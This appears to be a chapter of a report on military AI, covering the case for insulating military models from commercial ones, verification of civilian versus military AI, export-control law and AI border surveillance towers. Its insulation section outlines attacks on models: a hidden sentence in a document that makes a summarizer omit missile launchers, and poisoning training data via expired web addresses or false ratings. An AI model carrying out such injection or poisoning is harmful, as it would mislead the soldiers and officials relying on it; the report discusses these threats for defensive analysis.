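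### The argument for keeping military AI separate

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who criticized the labs' Pentagon contracts, had earlier made a broader case against military use of commercial models. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argued that officials focused too much on whether AI could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and neglected how armies were already using it for surveillance and finding targets. It concluded that armies may need to insulate their AI from commercial foundation models.

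The argument begins with personal data, because labs train their models on enormous amounts of web text, some of it about private people. Suppose a model has learned from scattered public posts where an engineer works, which gym he uses and what car he drives. An intelligence officer could ask the model to combine these details and work out where he will be on Tuesday evening. Khlaaf and colleagues cite Lavender, an Israeli system that relied on personal data to help select targets in Gaza, as a precedent, though they acknowledge that it is not a foundation model.

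This is the weakest part of their case, because an army doesn't need to get such data from a language model. Maven already takes in material from data brokers and the open web, which is likely to be more recent and accurate than what a model retains from training. Even if labs removed personal data from their training sets, an army could give the model the same data along with its question.

Their point about rivals is stronger. An enemy can subscribe to or download many of the models an army uses and practice attacks on them. Suppose an army adapts a published model to summarize captured documents. The enemy downloads the original and spends a year looking for a sentence that, when hidden in a document, makes the model omit missile launchers from its summary. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which attacks carried over from one model to others, so the sentence may well work on the army's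 version too. Practicing would be much harder against a model that only the army has.

An enemy can also tamper with a model before an army gets it. Some training datasets are lists of web addresses, so someone who buys an expired address can put false material there before a lab downloads it. People hired to rate a model's answers during training could deliberately give false ratings. Military engineers normally guard against sabotage by documenting where each part of a system came from and who worked on it, a practice called traceability. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial foundation models lack traceability because nobody can account for all the web pages and workers involved.

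Insulating military models from civilian ones would also have drawbacks. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a model built only for the military would still make mistakes, and that an enemy able to observe its answers might still extract some of its training data. Such a model would probably also be less capable because it would have less training data. EdgeRunner AI's 1.6 million military records would total 0.8 billion tokens, assuming 500 tokens each, while Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, nearly 19,000 times as many. A military developer could make up the difference with web text, but that would bring back the personal data and the planted pages.

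An army that buys from a defense firm is also exposed to weaknesses in commercial models if the firm builds on one, as EdgeRunner AI did. The model that graded EdgeRunner 20B's answers derives from another commercial model, Meta's Llama. A weakness planted in a commercial model could therefore reach soldiers through a company that has never sold to civilians.

Khlaaf and colleagues ask governments to assess whether military-only foundation models are feasible, but don't insist on complete separation. Partial separation already looks practical. For a narrow job like computer vision, an army can train a model on its own footage and record every image and everyone who labeled it. It can use a lab's model for travel forms, where a planted weakness would do little harm.

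Summarizing intelligence is the difficult case because the model needs broad knowledge but also reads documents that an enemy may have written. An army might reasonably use a commercial model for this if officers check the original documents before a strike. The insulation argument therefore supports using defense firms for narrow jobs such as recognizing vehicles, provided they can show where their models and data came from.

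### Telling civilian models from military ones

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper written at OpenAI, describes how the foundation models a country wants for its economy also strengthen its armed forces, so other countries can't easily tell which purpose it has in mind. If they assume the worst, they may arm themselves against a threat that doesn't exist.

Two properties determine how serious this is. Distinguishability is how easily another country can tell civilian from military uses of a technology. Convertibility is how cheaply and quickly someone can adapt the technology from one use to the other. Civilian and military uses of foundation models are hard to tell apart, and the models are easy to convert. A model that helps doctors make diagnoses could help medics sort wounded soldiers, and one that plans deliveries for a supermarket could plan them for an army.

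The table gives Hickey's ratings for what an inspector might examine.

| Item | Distinguishability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Very low | Developers keep the details secret, and the same methods serve both uses |
| Data | Low | Pre-training data are general, though fine-tuning data reveal more |
| Computing power | Low to medium | Governments can track advanced chips, but the chips have many uses |
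| Software around the model | Medium | The purpose depends on who uses it |
| Hardware | High | Military equipment is specialized, and others can watch its tests |

Computing power might be possible to monitor because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Inspectors could track the machines somewhat as they track uranium, and use satellites to look for data centers that use unusual amounts of electricity. But inspectors would learn only that a country was training a large model, not what the model was for.

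Converting the finished model might leave almost no trace. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than the original training. The result is also easy to hide, because a model with 20 billion parameters takes up roughly 10 gigabytes at about four bits per parameter and fits on a memory stick. In 2024, Hickey was somewhat reassured that all the companies making frontier models were American, because their rules against misuse provided some protection. This is less reassuring now that Chinese labs publish leading open-weight models.

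Weapons are easier to control by treaty than AI models are. Hickey's case study is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Inspectors could count the missiles and visit the sites. Because nobody can count the copies of a model, Hickey proposes, among other measures, limiting particular weapons platforms instead.

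Anduril's or Helsing's drones would suit such a treaty much better than ChatGPT would. An inspector can count aircraft, measure their fuel tanks and watch them fly. A government can also license each sale, because it involves a seller, a buyer and a physical shipment.

The autonomy software inside a drone is harder to inspect than its hardware. Two drones can look identical even if only one needs an operator's approval for every attack, and a technician could remove that requirement with a software update. A treaty could cap the number of armed drones of a certain size, but inspectors would struggle to verify a ban on autonomy.

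Civilian parts add to the difficulty. On July 6, 2026, an experimental Russian drone heading for propane tanks at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation which found that AI had guided the drone without a human operator and that the drone relied on Nvidia technology. A customs officer who saw only the drone's computer might not recognize it as part of a weapon.

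### What export law can catch

American law treats the two kinds of supplier very differently. Weapons, and software designed for them, fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. A company generally needs a State Department license to export them, and showing the design data to a foreign engineer can count as an export even inside the United States. Controlled items include flight control systems that let drones swarm. Licensing lets officials check the buyer before a firm like Shield AI ships such software abroad, but it can also delay sales to allies.

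Commercial models fall under the Commerce Department's looser Export Administration Regulations. These generally don't cover published technology, so a lab can post an open-weight model online without an export license. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

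That rule would have applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Khlaaf and colleagues had already criticized such thresholds because computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do in a military role. EdgeRunner 20B supports their objection, since it runs on a laptop but often tied with GPT-5.

Khlaaf and colleagues also mention a rule under which a foreign product may need American approval if controlled American content makes up 25 percent or more of it. The rule can work for a drone, because its parts have prices, but it is hard to see how anyone would calculate the American share of a model that a Chinese company trained partly on an American model's answers.

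On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries published draft rules that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalog of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of AI agents that serve national defense, and of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. These bans depend partly on whom a system serves and what data it was trained on. That may suit AI better than a list of products, since the same model can have civilian or military uses, but it requires officials to know what each system does.

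The draft leaves some large gaps. It covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through an API, and it exempts technology that developers have already made public, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes the first gap as a distinction between transferring technology and providing access. The distinction makes sense for trade, but a foreign developer can distill a model with access alone. Foreign armies could also keep using the Chinese models that are already public.

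Officials say the revision is part of routine trade management and is not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The revision was still a draft in late October, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the ministries published it.

Published models are therefore the hardest to control under either country's rules. A general who worries that an enemy will get the army's AI has a legal reason to prefer a defense firm's product, unless the firm built it on a model that anyone can download.

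### What comes back from the military

The military has long paid for technology that civilians later used. Apple's Siri, for example, grew out of a project funded by the Pentagon's research agency. Today general model labs have more money for AI than most military laboratories, so the military is more likely to supply civilian AI with experienced people and useful features than with whole inventions.

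People carry knowledge in both directions, and the public evidence of this is strongest for defense firms such as Palantir and Anduril. In These Times' *Biden's Invisible Border Wall* reports that 12 of Anduril's 17 hired lobbyists were former government officials. In early 2021, the company was trying to persuade Congress to expand its border surveillance program. Former officials can explain an agency's needs to engineers, and they can also help a company sell the agency unnecessary products.

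A feature that the armed forces need can also help a company sell its general product. For Palantir, the ability to swap language models is one such feature.

The labs have even more opportunity to reuse what they learn from military work, because their military and civilian models can be built on the same base model. If officers' complaints helped a lab make its model better at reading map references, and the lab included the improvement in its next public model, delivery drivers would benefit, but so would an enemy army that used the model. No such case is public, and outsiders would have trouble recognizing one because labs seldom explain where a particular improvement came from.

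### Surveillance towers on the Mexican border

Defense firms sell far more surveillance equipment to border agencies than general model labs do. Anduril first deployed its Sentry Towers on the US border with Mexico in a pilot program with US Customs and Border Protection, according to 404 Media. A civilian agency was therefore one of the first customers of a company that now sells mainly to the military.

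Older systems used buried sensors that could trigger a camera to turn toward them, but this seldom worked. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told The Markup (2024) that AI points the camera in Anduril's towers and uses computer vision to detect, identify and track objects. The tower then alerts an agent. Its object detection closely resembles the task of finding a truck in an image and drawing a yellow box around it.

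*The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026), an MIT Technology Review investigation into why people die near border surveillance towers, recounts the death of José Morales Bernal. He crossed into New Mexico on April 8, 2024, within range of three Anduril towers, and died of exposure. His body lay 360 feet from the nearest tower, and workers at a landfill noticed him before the Border Patrol did.

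Reporters compared nearly 4,000 sites where human remains were found with the positions of nearly 600 towers. They found that more than 1,050 people had died within a tower's advertised range between 2015 and early 2026, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The towers came from Anduril, Elbit Systems and General Dynamics. More than 110 of the deaths occurred near autonomous towers that Anduril had built since 2021.

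These figures aren't enough to determine whose towers work best. Anduril's towers account for about a tenth of the deaths, but they have been in place for fewer years. A fair comparison would require the number of people who passed each tower and the share of them it detected.

Anduril correctly replied that a death near a tower does not mean the tower missed the person. A hill may have blocked the view, the tower may have been out of order, or agents may have received an alert and not responded. But hills don't explain most cases. In California, the Times of San Diego counted at least 138 cases in four years, and a camera would have had a clear view of more than half the places where the remains lay, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

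Current and former agents and officials said that the software sometimes classified groups of people as cattle and that agents were too busy to answer every alert. Making the software more likely to label a shape as a person could add to the agents' workload, because they would also receive more false alerts about cattle.

Better detection may not prevent deaths outside the towers' range either, because a tower that detects everyone in front of it could still push others deeper into the desert. Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) describes a 2025 study which found that people who avoided surveillance zones lost twice as much water on their longer routes. The study did not specifically examine AI towers.

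Responsibility is as hard to assign here as it is after an air strike. Anduril points out that CBP operates the towers after delivery. CBP says it evaluates them on detection, agents' responses, agents' safety and mission results, but it does not formally investigate whether a tower should have detected someone who died. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), sources told reporters that the agency had never audited deaths near the towers, although it could have done so since at least 2015.

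Border surveillance may also provide developers with training data. A CBP document mentions keeping images for 30 days, but adds that training data "should not be deleted." EFF's *California Coastal Community Must Reject CBP's AI-Powered Surveillance Tower* (2026) objects that taxpayers would be paying to improve Anduril's product. If the company also used the images to train its military software, pictures of people in a Californian town could help a weapon recognize people. There is no public evidence that Anduril does this, but a contract could prohibit it.

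The government plans to expand from about 800 border surveillance towers to 2,300 by 2034, at a cost of $1 billion, and the law now requires every new tower to have AI. In October 2025, a few months after the Pentagon cut its test office, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes Customs and Border Protection, closed the office that oversaw its major spending programs. MIT Technology Review has called for a full audit of deaths near the towers. Generals as well as border officials could learn how often the software mistakes a person for a cow if the audit included the towers' detection records.
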